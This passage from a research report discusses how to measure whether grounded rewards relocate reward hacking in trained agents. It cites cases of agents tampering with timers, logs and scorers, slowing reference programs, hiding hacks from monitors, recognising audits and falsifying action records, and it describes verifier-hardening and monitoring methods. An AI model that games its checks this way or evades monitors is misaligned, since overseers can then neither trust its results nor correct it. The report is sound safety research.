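These checks divide the total error in a score among the links. Suppose a kernel's score corresponds to a speed-up of 10. The log also gives 10, but the protected copy of the clock reading gives 4. A separate machine confirms the 4, and users get 1.5. The total error is 8.5, with 6 from the log and 2.5 from the test inputs. The clock and the scoring code are working properly. Someone then has to inspect the kernel, because a bug or ordinary tuning can also cause an error at a link.

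The reference program belongs on the list because a speed-up is a ratio of two running times, and an agent can manipulate either one. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that got a recorded speed-up of more than 93,000 by slowing the reference down. That model could read the verifier's source code, and models without it never found this hack in 49 attempts at the same task. An experimenter who re-timed only the agent's kernel would see an ordinary running time and might not realise where the speed-up came from.

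Runs that contain several hacks can make hacking appear to have moved when it hasn't. Thaman records every kind of hack in a run, but also gives each run a primary category according to a fixed order, in which tampering comes first and reading leaked answers comes fourth. If an agent does both in one run, the run counts as tampering. If the company then makes tampering impossible and the agent keeps reading the answers, a run like this counts as leakage, so leakage appears to rise although the agent reads the answers no more often than before. The experimenter should therefore use primary categories only to calculate totals, and compare links using every hack found.

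A hack can also keep a run out of the data. Thaman's list includes attempts to disrupt the evaluation, for example by running out of time so that the run counts as incomplete instead of failed. If the experimenter drops incomplete runs, an agent that does this will seem to hack less than it does. It is safer to treat missing scores as failures and to report how many there are in each arm.

Failed attempts to tamper with the measurement are worth counting too. Locking the log file stops attacks on it from succeeding, but an agent that still tries to alter the log in a fifth of its runs will probably succeed if it ever finds a way around the lock.

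### The displaced share

Suppose each episode contains at most one hack, and the counts are as follows:

| Where the hack acts | Judge arm | Grounded arm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's opinion | 30% | 1% |
| Test inputs | 0.5% | 6% |
| Clock and reference | 0.5% | 9% |
| Log | 0.5% | 3% |
| Scoring code | 0.5% | 4% |
| **All boundary hacks** | **2%** | **22%** |
| **All hacks** | **32%** | **23%** |

The displaced share is the rise in hacking at the measurement boundary divided by the fall in hacking elsewhere:

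$$\frac{H_{\text{boundary}}^{\text{grounded}} - H_{\text{boundary}}^{\text{judge}}}{H_{\text{old}}^{\text{judge}} - H_{\text{old}}^{\text{grounded}}} = \frac{22 - 2}{30 - 1} = \frac{20}{29} \approx 0.69$$

Boundary hacks increased by about 69 for every 100 fewer attempts to fool the judge, a displaced share of about 0.69. A share of 1 would mean that the combined total had not changed, and a share above 1 would mean that grounding had increased it. A negative share would mean that boundary hacks had also become rarer.

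Total hacking fell by 9 percentage points, or more than a quarter, while boundary hacking rose elevenfold. The experimenter should report both figures, although neither measures how much harm each hack does. If a kernel with a false boast is worth 10 points less to users than an honest one, and a kernel that tampers with the measurement is worth 50 points less, the average loss per episode is 4 points in the judge arm and 11.1 in the grounded arm, almost three times as much despite less hacking overall.

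The displaced share is unreliable when judge-fooling falls only slightly. With 1,000 audited episodes in each arm, the estimate of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.80. If judge-fooling instead fell only from 3% to 2% while boundary hacks rose from 2% to 4%, the displaced share would be 2, but the confidence interval for the fall would run from about −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. With the same rise in boundary hacks, a fall of 2.4 points would give a share of 0.8, a fall of 0.1 points would give 20, and no fall would leave the share undefined.

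*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods of scoring robots' behaviour, warns that a similar ratio has the same problem. That ratio is the improvement seen by an independent panel divided by the improvement in the training score, and the survey recommends reporting both improvements alongside it. The experimenter can likewise report both the rise and the fall, and calculate the displaced share only if the fall exceeds a minimum fixed beforehand.

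Criminologists face a similar question when extra policing in one district may push burglary into the surrounding streets. One of their measures, the *weighted displacement quotient*, compares the number of crimes in the policed district (*A*), a buffer zone around it (*B*) and a control area that the policing should not affect (*C*), before and after the change:

$$\frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

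Dividing by *C* removes citywide trends. When policing reduces crime in the district, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one means that the buffer zone benefited too. If crime in the control area stays constant, substituting the judge-fooling figures for *A* and the boundary-hack figures for *B* gives −0.69, so the displaced share is the quotient with its sign reversed.

If the company switched one agent from the judge to the stopwatch halfway through training, it would need a second copy of the agent that kept the judge, to serve as the control area. Boundary hacks might have become more common anyway as the agent improved. The analogy is weaker for finding the displaced hacks, because an experimenter can't be sure of having listed every link that an agent might attack, whereas a criminologist can draw the buffer zone on a map.

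### Crossing the reward with the boundary

The two agents may have differed in their access to test files and logs as well as in their reward, so a displaced share of 0.69 does not prove that the change of reward caused the shift. A *two-by-two design* separates these explanations by training four groups of agents, one for each combination of reward (judged or grounded) and boundary (open or hardened). Agents can reach the tests, clock, log and scoring code only when the boundary is open. The judged agents get the same files as the grounded ones, even though the tests do not affect the judged agents' reward.

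Each hypothesis makes a prediction for all four cells:

| | Judged, open | Judged, hardened | Grounded, open | Grounded, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | True value falls; judge-fooling is common | Much the same as with an open boundary | No fall in true value | No fall in true value |
| Delay | True value falls early | True value falls early | True value falls later | True value falls later, perhaps later still |
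| Relocation | Judge-fooling is common; boundary hacks are rare | Judge-fooling is common; boundary hacks are rare | Judge-fooling is rare; boundary hacks are common | Judge-fooling is rare; boundary hacks become rare or move to a link that is still open |

Suppose that with an open boundary, boundary hacks occur in 2% of episodes under a judge and 22% under a grounded reward. With a hardened boundary, the figures are 1% and 3%. Grounding then raises boundary hacking by 20 percentage points when the boundary is open but by only 2 when it is hardened. The 18-point difference is the part of the rise that depends on access. If grounding reduces judge-fooling by 29 points in both cases, hardening cuts the displaced share from 0.69 (20/29) to 0.07 (2/29).

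The design also helps explain a delayed fall in true value. Making the clock tamper-proof should postpone or prevent the fall if it comes from tampering with the clock, but should make little difference if it comes from unrepresentative test inputs.

The 18-point figure combines uncertain rates from four cells, so estimating it as precisely as a difference between two cells takes about twice as many runs per cell, or about four times as many in total. The experimenter also has to confirm that honest work still passes in the hardened cells, because a verifier that rejects everything would have no successful hacks but would be useless as a reward.

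### What hardening has achieved so far

Most published experiments cover only the grounded half of this design. Thaman compared an open and a hardened boundary for the 13 models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, and also tested each of the four defences alone:

| Defence | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| File names or codes that change between tasks | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
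| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| A protected grader with strict rules on format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models solved 83.2% of tasks with the open boundary and 82.8% with the hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simple defences therefore blocked most hacks with little or no reduction in the number of tasks the models solved legitimately.

Thaman does not give the rate for each kind of hack after hardening, so we cannot tell directly whether any kind became more common. However, the totals limit how much hacking could have moved from one category to another. Only 0.8% of runs still contained a hack, so if each run counts once, under its primary category, the categories that rose gained at most 0.8 percentage points in total. The other categories fell by that gain plus the net fall of 5.7 points. Therefore, at most 0.8/6.5, or about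 12%, of their fall could have been displaced to other categories in Thaman's list.

This limit applies only to hacks that Thaman's rules recognise. The models also had no training on the hardened tasks, so they could not learn new hacks by trial and error. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a hacker keeps looking for weaknesses. In their *hacker–fixer loop*, one model, the hacker, tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, and a second model, the fixer, repairs the tests to block whatever worked. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the repair is kept only if the solver passes. The hacker tries again on the repaired version and often finds a different weakness, much as the model in SocioHack kept finding loopholes after each new rule.

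A relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, served as hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired tests. With instructions for publicly reported exploits, the repairs lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Without instructions, its success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

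The difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks check solutions. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment used the same verifier, so one good repair protected every task. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, and a repair to one often doesn't protect another. On KernelBench, though, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save computing time, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling kernels without anyone noticing at the time.

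Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, extended this work in October 2026. Before starting the loop, they isolated the verifier by copying only the agent's finished output into a fresh sandbox and running the tests there. They hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and had three stronger models attack them. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in the following share of attempts:

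| What the attacker could use | Original tests | After isolation | After full hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task description | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation stops an agent from altering the tests directly, but it does not fix tests that check the wrong things. An attacker that could read the source code found those weaknesses almost every time. Isolation cut GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate with published exploits from 88.2% to 3.9%, but its success rate when it could read the source code was 82.4% before isolation and 89.9% after. An experimenter who tried only published exploits would have concluded that isolation had almost solved the problem. Even after full hardening, attackers with the source code succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts, depending on the model.

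Repeated repair worked better than a single repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repaired it once, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded in 72.5% of attempts when it had the source code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The single repair also skipped the checks that protect honest solutions, and Opus 5 succeeded on 83% of honest attempts, compared with 94% after isolation alone. In a two-by-two experiment, a repair like that could lower measured performance in the hardened cells even if hacking didn't change.

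Zeng and colleagues also report that, of 295 tasks that Opus 5 could hack from the description alone before hardening, 201 withstood three further attempts afterward. Three failed attempts are only weak evidence that any single task can't be hacked, because an attack that works 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time.

These attackers were told to cheat, so their success rates measure how much opportunity remains. Thaman's hack rates also depend on how inclined the models were to cheat, because they had no such instructions. Relocation requires both opportunity and inclination. Before training agents in the hardened cells, the experimenter should give a strong model the source code, have it attack the boundary, and report how often it succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, the hardening has only made attacks more difficult, not prevented them.

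Hacking can also move to a language model that judges answers, because many grounded rewards still include one. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that use simulated phone apps. The verifier compares each action with the correct one, using exact matching for details such as an email's identifier and a language model for free text. When Froger and colleagues used an early version as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, and the language model accepted wrong answers. This happened on search tasks, where the only action that counts is the message containing the answer, so exact matching could check very little. They report that adding a check on writing style stopped the hack in later experiments. A list of links should therefore include every model that helps to compute the reward.

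### Why unseen relocation looks like removal

Suppose the grounded agent in the running example invents a kind of tampering that none of the checks detects, and this tampering accounts for the entire 20-point rise in boundary hacks. The experimenter would then record boundary hacks in 2% of episodes in both arms, while judge-fooling fell from 30% to 1%. The measured displaced share would be zero, and grounding would appear to have removed nearly all hacking, with the total falling from 32% to 3%.

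The experimenter can also use the independent check on true value to add a category for unexplained failures, meaning episodes with a high score and a low true value in which no link shows a fault. If this category grows with optimisation pressure, the list of links is probably incomplete. Some of these failures may be ordinary bugs rather than hacking, so the experimenter needs to inspect a sample closely.

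This works only if the independent check does not rely on the corrupted data. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published an early benchmark for a difficult version of the problem, which they called *measurement tampering*. An AI manipulates several measurements so that they all falsely indicate success, and a detector has to distinguish these cases from real successes. Adding more measurements gives little protection if the AI can alter all of them.

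In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

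Reading an agent's written reasoning can reveal hacks that a fixed rule would miss, but it won't reveal all of them. Among Thaman's models that showed their reasoning, 72% of runs with a hack included an explicit justification for it, so an auditor who relied on the reasoning could have missed the other 28%. An agent may also learn to conceal more when a monitor affects its reward. If concealment is more common in the grounded arm, the audit will underestimate the displaced share.

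### What robots reveal about physical measurements

The kernel company can copy clock readings to a protected machine and rerun a kernel as often as it likes. Physical outcomes are harder to check. In a simulator, a program can look up a cup's exact position to determine whether a robot put the cup on a shelf. On a real robot, software has to estimate that position from sensors such as cameras. Wan and colleagues report that exact checks of this kind exist only in simulation, and that models trained on images and text have become the usual substitute on real hardware.

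Measuring an outcome in the physical world often involves a judgement. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which advanced models made errors that a person would easily avoid, such as marking a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. A robot trained on such judgements could learn to make failures look like successes.

The experimenter has to decide beforehand how to classify this behaviour, because the choice can change the conclusion. This report counts fooling the model that interprets the camera image as a boundary hack, since that model is part of the sensor. Suppose all of the 20-point rise in boundary hacks in the running example came from fooling a camera model. If the experimenter classified this as judge-fooling instead, judge-fooling would fall by only 9 points, boundary hacks would not rise, and the displaced share would drop from 0.69 to zero.

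Little is known about how often robots exploit learned verifiers. Wan and colleagues found that developers test their own reward models for resistance to hacking but have no shared benchmark for comparing them. They propose showing a panel of other verifiers the behaviour that the training verifier accepted at each stage of training, and reporting how much of it the panel rejects.

To test for relocation, the panel should also use different sensors. If every verifier uses the same camera image, a gripper that only appears to hold the cup from that angle can pass every check. A second camera might reveal the gap between the gripper and the cup, and a scale under the shelf would show whether the cup had reached the shelf.

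Each check makes errors, which can vary with the kind of behaviour it examines. In one comparison that Wan and colleagues describe, a verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and computer-generated video of the same tasks. In another case, a check for dangerous behaviour raised an alarm in two of 50 runs in which nobody had attacked the robot. At that false-alarm rate of around 4%, the experimenter could not distinguish a boundary hack rate of 2% from no hacking, but could detect a rise to 22%.

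## Ruling out other causes of the same results

A grounded arm can stay level, turn late or show more boundary hacks for reasons unrelated to grounding. The experimenter can prepare for the likeliest of these by adding controls before training starts:

| Apparent result | Another possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No fall in true value | The agent had almost stopped learning | Count the training steps in which rewards differed, and plant an easy loophole in separate runs |
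| A fall in true value | Training was unstable | Train another arm on the best available measure of true value |
| A later turning point | Random errors slowed learning | Add random errors to the judge's scores |
| Fewer hacks | The detector missed them, or the agent recognised the audit | Keep a second detector out of training, and disguise the audit |
| More boundary hacks | Auditors mistook honest work for hacking | Run each suspect against a trusted solution, and hide which arm it came from |

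### An agent that has almost stopped learning

An agent trained by comparing groups of answers to the same problem learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. An arm is *starved* if this happens in most training steps. A pass/fail reward starves an arm whose agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Once 98% of kernels pass the tests, about 85% of groups of eight contain only passes, so the reward hardly pushes the agent towards either better kernels or hacks.

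The outcome-only arm of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* is an extreme case. It was rewarded just for stating the right decision, and it had no learning signal in 137 of its 150 steps. There was little hacking because the model learned little, so the fact that its true score hardly moved doesn't show that the reward resists hacking.

A starved arm isn't necessarily safe. In a second implementation, this arm's true score ended between 0.019 and 0.094 below that of the exact-reward arm. The largest loss is about the same as the loss from a reward that the agent was actively hacking (0.093), even though the outcome-only reward was still at its maximum. The few remaining updates can apparently change the agent's behavior without changing the reward.

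The experimenter should therefore record the share of steps in which rewards differed, and compare the arms after equal numbers of such steps as well as at matched divergence. For a more direct test, the company could plant a loophole in a few separate runs by adding a file that the agent can edit to give any kernel full marks. If the grounded agent learns to do this as quickly as the judged agent, its training can produce hacks, so their absence from the main runs is stronger evidence that grounding prevented them.

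### The exact-oracle experiment

This experiment on explaining access-control decisions had several arms, including the outcome-only one, to compare different faults in a reward. Each access request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, with 124,416 possible combinations of values. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Ten features form only 1,024 sets, so a program can check them all and list every minimal reason.

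The exact reward depends on two shares. Precision *P* is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall *R* is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. The explanation mentioned earlier, which cited eight features when three mattered, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. The faulty reward used in its training gave it 1.00.

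The researchers built seven kinds of faulty verifier, each with one fault, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against them for 150 steps. All runs started from a true score of 0.731:

| What the verifier does | Final true score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 | Control |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.667 and 0.639 | Hacked |
| Ignores precision | 0.692 | Hacked |
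| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | Starved |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 | Diluted |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 | Diluted |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Confuses certain similar features | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | Little or no harm |
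| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

In the hacked runs, the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features. Its reported reward reached 0.940 in the first hacked run. In the second, the number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, but the explanations became slightly shorter, so a monitor that flagged long answers would have missed the hack.

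Dilution can lower the true score as much as hacking does. With 30% noise, the true score ended lower than in either the recall-only run or the first padded run, although the model had found nothing to exploit. The true score alone cannot distinguish dilution from hacking, but the other records can. The noisy verifier's score ended below the true score, and the model cited slightly fewer features than before. An experimenter who sees true value fall in a grounded arm should therefore check whether the recorded outcome rose and which behaviour became more common.

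The verifiers in the last three rows often scored explanations inaccurately but usually ranked pairs of them correctly. Removing the most important rule changes about 10% of all the policy's decisions, but the verifier then scores the worse explanation higher in only 4.2% of test pairs. Training on differences within a group depends mostly on ranking, so errors that preserve the ranking do little harm.

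The language-model verifier was too generous at first, scoring explanations at 0.884 when the exact score was 0.731. The researchers informally expected the model to exploit this, but the run finished level with the exact arm. This is only one run, but it points to a risk in comparing a judge with a stopwatch. If the judge ranks answers well enough, the judge arm will not over-optimise, and there will be no Goodhart effect for grounding to remove.

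### Predicting damage, and the limits of the prediction

The researchers also tested the verifiers without training a model. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded and incomplete ones, and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. They call this share the *selection error*, $s$. It was only 0.09 for the language-model verifier, which fits that run's harmless result, although they measured it after the run had finished. If $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards differed, the final true score fell short of the exact arm's by roughly

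$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. In one padded run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.21, close to the actual 0.204. For the outcome-only reward it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

The kernel company could run a similar test by writing kernels of known quality, some with known tricks, and counting how often the stopwatch ranks a worse kernel above a better one. It should not expect the formula to predict the size of the damage, because $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18 on the second implementation. But in both cases, verifiers that scored too high did more harm for the same selection error.

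The effect of padding was also much smaller there. In all ten comparisons, which used different models and settings, the sufficiency reward ended below the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But the shortfall was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the weight precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference.

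As the researchers had predicted, the starting agent's ability affected the result. Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 to padding after brief initial training and 0.087 after longer initial training. A grounded arm might therefore look safe because its agent was too weak to benefit from a hack.

The experiment covers one artificial family of tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters, and several arms were run only once. The researchers also tried training on 14 real public policies, but that task was so easy that even the exact arm had no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the measured losses was distinguishable from zero.

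An earlier training recipe, with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on update size, produced another kind of false result. One run with the exact reward collapsed to a true score of 0.401, and a run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. Each figure comes from only eight test requests, but the falls are too large to be measurement error. A Goodhart effect cannot explain a collapse under the exact reward. If an arm trained on the best available measure falls along with the grounded arm, the experimenter should check the training program for faults before attributing the fall to the stopwatch.

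### Random errors and errors an agent can exploit

A stopwatch makes random errors, because the same kernel takes slightly different times on different runs. It can also make systematic errors, which depend on what the kernel does, such as failing to time part of the kernel's work. An agent can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error in test results a model can tolerate during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted all the test results for a group of answers. On 90 other problems, scored correctly, the average reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the result from error-free training at inversion rates of up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Those differences are smaller than the uncertainty,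 since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The algebra explains why this works. Let $A$ be the correct learning signal for a group. Inverting every result reverses it, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average signal is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% corruption, the signal still points in the right direction and keeps 60% of its average strength. At 50% corruption, it disappears, except for a small format penalty that Plesner and colleagues left uncorrupted.

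Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which both models started at about 20% correct and reached 90% with an accurate verifier. They then gave the verifier different faults:

| Fault | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Learns more slowly, then reaches a similar level |
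| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Learns more slowly, then reaches a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The model added "Certainly" to the front of otherwise normal reasoning. To include "python", it wrote what looked like a program and made up the output, so training reinforced a bad method of doing arithmetic.

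The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well the models turned out. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept wrong answers on only one side of the right one, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided fault probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

A better predictor was whether answers that triggered the fault were usually better or worse than other answers to the same problem. Common triggers in worse answers led to collapse, while common triggers in better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers in worse answers tended to fade. The kernel company could check this before training by grouping the starting agent's kernels by suspicious behaviour and comparing each group's true speed with that of other kernels for the same problem.

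The two papers are compatible. Both find that moderate random errors do little lasting damage. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled tests do not cover persistent blind spots, so their title is broader than their evidence. They also trained Qwen3 8B against a judge with 4 billion parameters, whose errors depended on the code it read. Performance peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose, which they call consistent with over-optimisation. With a larger judge, performance peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests, though each judge had only one run.

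The noise percentage in the exact-oracle experiment measures something different from the 15% noise that training is claimed to tolerate, so the experiment doesn't necessarily contradict that claim. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations, because $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. The experimenter should therefore report the share of rewards that are wrong, as well as the setting that produced the errors.

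In the comparison between judge and stopwatch, random timing errors could make grounding appear to delay Goodhart effects when it doesn't. A noisy clock slows learning, so the grounded arm may reach its turning point at a later step even if its reward is no harder to exploit. A useful control is a second judge arm with enough random noise added to its scores that it learns as slowly as the grounded arm. If noise alone delays the turning point as much as grounding did, the delay is not evidence that measured outcomes are better. Averaging several timings of each kernel also reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove systematic ones.

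When an accurate verifier is used occasionally, a model can show signs of hacking even though its answers are correct. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate verifier at every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, "Certainly", and learned to combine it with correct work. An experimenter who counted every "Certainly" as a hack would then report widespread hacking even though most of the answers were correct.

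### Hacks that the detector misses

A falling hack count can mean that the agent has learned to hide its hacks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites a 2025 paper in which Bowen Baker and colleagues observed this under strong optimisation against a model that read an agent's explanations. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn that an agent may evade a monitor of its visible text once the monitor becomes part of the training signal.

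Training an agent against a monitor does not always teach it to hide its cheating. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's internal states while it writes code. When they used the monitor's score as a strong penalty in training, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor remained accurate as the agent changed. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with at most three attempts each, so the result may not extend to more capable agents.

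The simplest precaution is to keep all detectors out of the reward in both arms. This is hard because grounded rewards often include rules against known hacks, such as the *Kevin* project's zero score for kernels with error handling. Such a rule is a detector that the agent trains against. The experimenter therefore needs a second detector, based on different evidence, that never affects training. If the rule catches fewer violations over time but the second detector still finds as many hacks, the agent has learned to evade the rule.

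A detector can also miss attempts that fail. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 records of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems, and labelled separately whether the agent tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut worked. They trained some monitors to recognise only successful exploits. Where the agent could edit the tests, these monitors scored an attempted shortcut above an honest solution to the same problem 13% to 65% of the time (chance is 50%). Monitors trained to recognise attempts did so 96% to nearly 100% of the time. In the arms with a hardened boundary, most attacks should fail, so a monitor trained on successes could indicate that the agent had stopped attacking the clock when it was still trying.

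The models in two arms of an experiment can also hack different tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares how often monitors caught hacks by gpt-oss-20b and by models with extra character training. All the monitors used thresholds that wrongly flagged 2% of honest passes. The monitors caught different shares of the two groups' hacks, mainly because the groups had hacked different tasks. Most of the gap disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model had hacked.

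A detector might catch 90% of hacks on one set of tasks and 40% on another, with a 2% false-alarm rate on both. Suppose both arms hack in 20% of episodes, but the judge arm does three quarters of its hacking on the first set and the grounded arm does three quarters on the second. The detector then catches 77.5% of the judge arm's hacks and 52.5% of the grounded arm's. It flags 17.1% of episodes in the judge arm and 12.1% in the grounded arm, so grounding appears to have reduced hacking by nearly a third even though both arms hack equally often.

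If the experimenter knows the detection rate $a$ and the false-alarm rate $b$, the hack rate $h$ follows from the flagged share $o$:

$$h = \frac{o-b}{a-b}$$

For the grounded arm, this gives $(12.1-2)/(52.5-2)$, or 20%, which is the correct value. The experimenter can estimate $a$ by mixing known hacks into the audits, with tasks and hacks in the proportions that occur in each arm, and counting how many the detector finds. A separate comparison on tasks that both arms hacked requires fewer assumptions. Neither method corrects for a kind of hack that nobody thought to include.

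### Programs and agents that recognise a test

Some hacks work only because the program can detect that a test is running. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass a software project's tests without fixing the reported fault. One patch checked which functions had called it and behaved differently inside two of the tests. Rajan also examined records of agents' work that developers had kept as training data because the work passed its tests. In one record, the patch recognised the starting values of the tests' random-number generator and looked up the answers in a table.

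Such a program can pass an independent check that resembles the training test. If the company re-times a kernel on a separate machine but keeps the same function names, random seeds and order of calls, the kernel may detect the new test too. The re-timing should change all of these. A kernel that doesn't depend on them will still give correct answers in about the same time, whereas one that does will probably fail or slow down.

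The agent might also stop hacking when it recognises an audit, which would look like removal. The experimenter can avoid part of this problem by auditing outputs from ordinary training episodes, chosen at random after the agent has finished them, instead of setting special audit tasks. The experimenter can also give the agent the same tasks in two forms, one with obvious signs of an audit and one without. If hacking is much rarer in the form with obvious signs, audits of that kind underestimate it. If the rates match, the agent may have ignored the signs, or it may have recognised both forms as tests.

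### Honest work that auditors call hacking

Labelling errors can make Goodhart effects appear to have relocated when they haven't, and Rajan's audit of 49 tasks shows how common these errors are. Each task came with a *gold patch*, the accepted repair. Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests on 14 tasks, which suggests that 28.6% were hackable. But on three of those 14, the only successful "exploits" were the gold patch itself or equivalent code. Rajan removed these three from the hackable count, which lowered the rate to 22.4%.

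The error was larger when the attacker couldn't see the gold patch. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote 91 passing patches under this condition, and 28 of them matched the real repair. It described one as a "minimal true fix". When a repair is small, making it properly may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

The attacker's strength also affects the results. Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of the same tasks when shown part of each gold patch, compared with 22.4% for Sonnet 4. An experimenter who uses a newer model to attack the grounded arm's tests than to attack the judge arm could therefore mistake a better attacker for a weaker boundary.

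A patch can differ from the trusted solution, or gold patch, without being wrong. Rajan ran 873 patches from the agents' training data that had passed their tests but did not match the gold patch. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the gold patch on a case described in the task, but a language model that reviewed the differences judged only 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Many others differed in harmless ways, such as the order of results, and in 15 cases the agent had followed the task description more closely than the gold patch did. No person labelled these cases, but a second model's review would put the share of wrong patches at 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong, or 10.5% if either one was enough.

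Auditors' errors matter if they are more common in one arm. Scoring code with a stopwatch may encourage unusual but legitimate solutions, which auditors are more likely to mistake for hacks. Suppose boundary hacks really occur in 2% of episodes in both arms, but auditors also mislabel honest work as boundary hacks in 1% of judged episodes and 12% of grounded ones. If judge-fooling falls from 30% to 1%, the displaced share will appear to be (14 − 3)/(30 − 1), or about 0.38, although the true rate of boundary hacks is the same in both arms.

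The best first check is to run a suspect program beside a trusted one to see whether they behave differently. Someone who does not know which arm the program came from should then decide whether the difference matters. New tests also need checking before use. When a language model wrote tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the gold patch. When a model judged that such tests blocked the exploits, it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by execution. Hidden tests of this quality could make true value appear to fall in an arm that was still improving.

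Even accurate labels can lead to a false conclusion about cause. Rajan compared 134 public submissions and found that their success rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap doesn't show that the submissions exploited weak tests, because most of it reflected how easy the tasks were to pass. All 28 hackable tasks were among the 32 that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any way, and the gap for those 32 was almost as large, at 27.1 points. After Rajan combined three attacker runs and compared hackable tasks only with other passable ones, a modest difference remained (*p* = 0.014). An experimenter who wants to know whether grounded agents benefit from weak tests should make the same comparison.

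## Writing the predictions down before the experiment

Even with good controls, an experimenter who sees the results before writing down predictions can usually find a way to keep a favourite hypothesis. Suppose true value in the grounded arm rises to 70 and then drops to 62 at 36 nats. Someone who expected removal could call the peak a lucky batch of kernels, publish the curve only as far as 32 nats, or argue that the trick behind the drop is clever engineering and not a hack. Any of these might be justified, but readers can't know whether the experimenter would have done the same if the curve had gone the other way.

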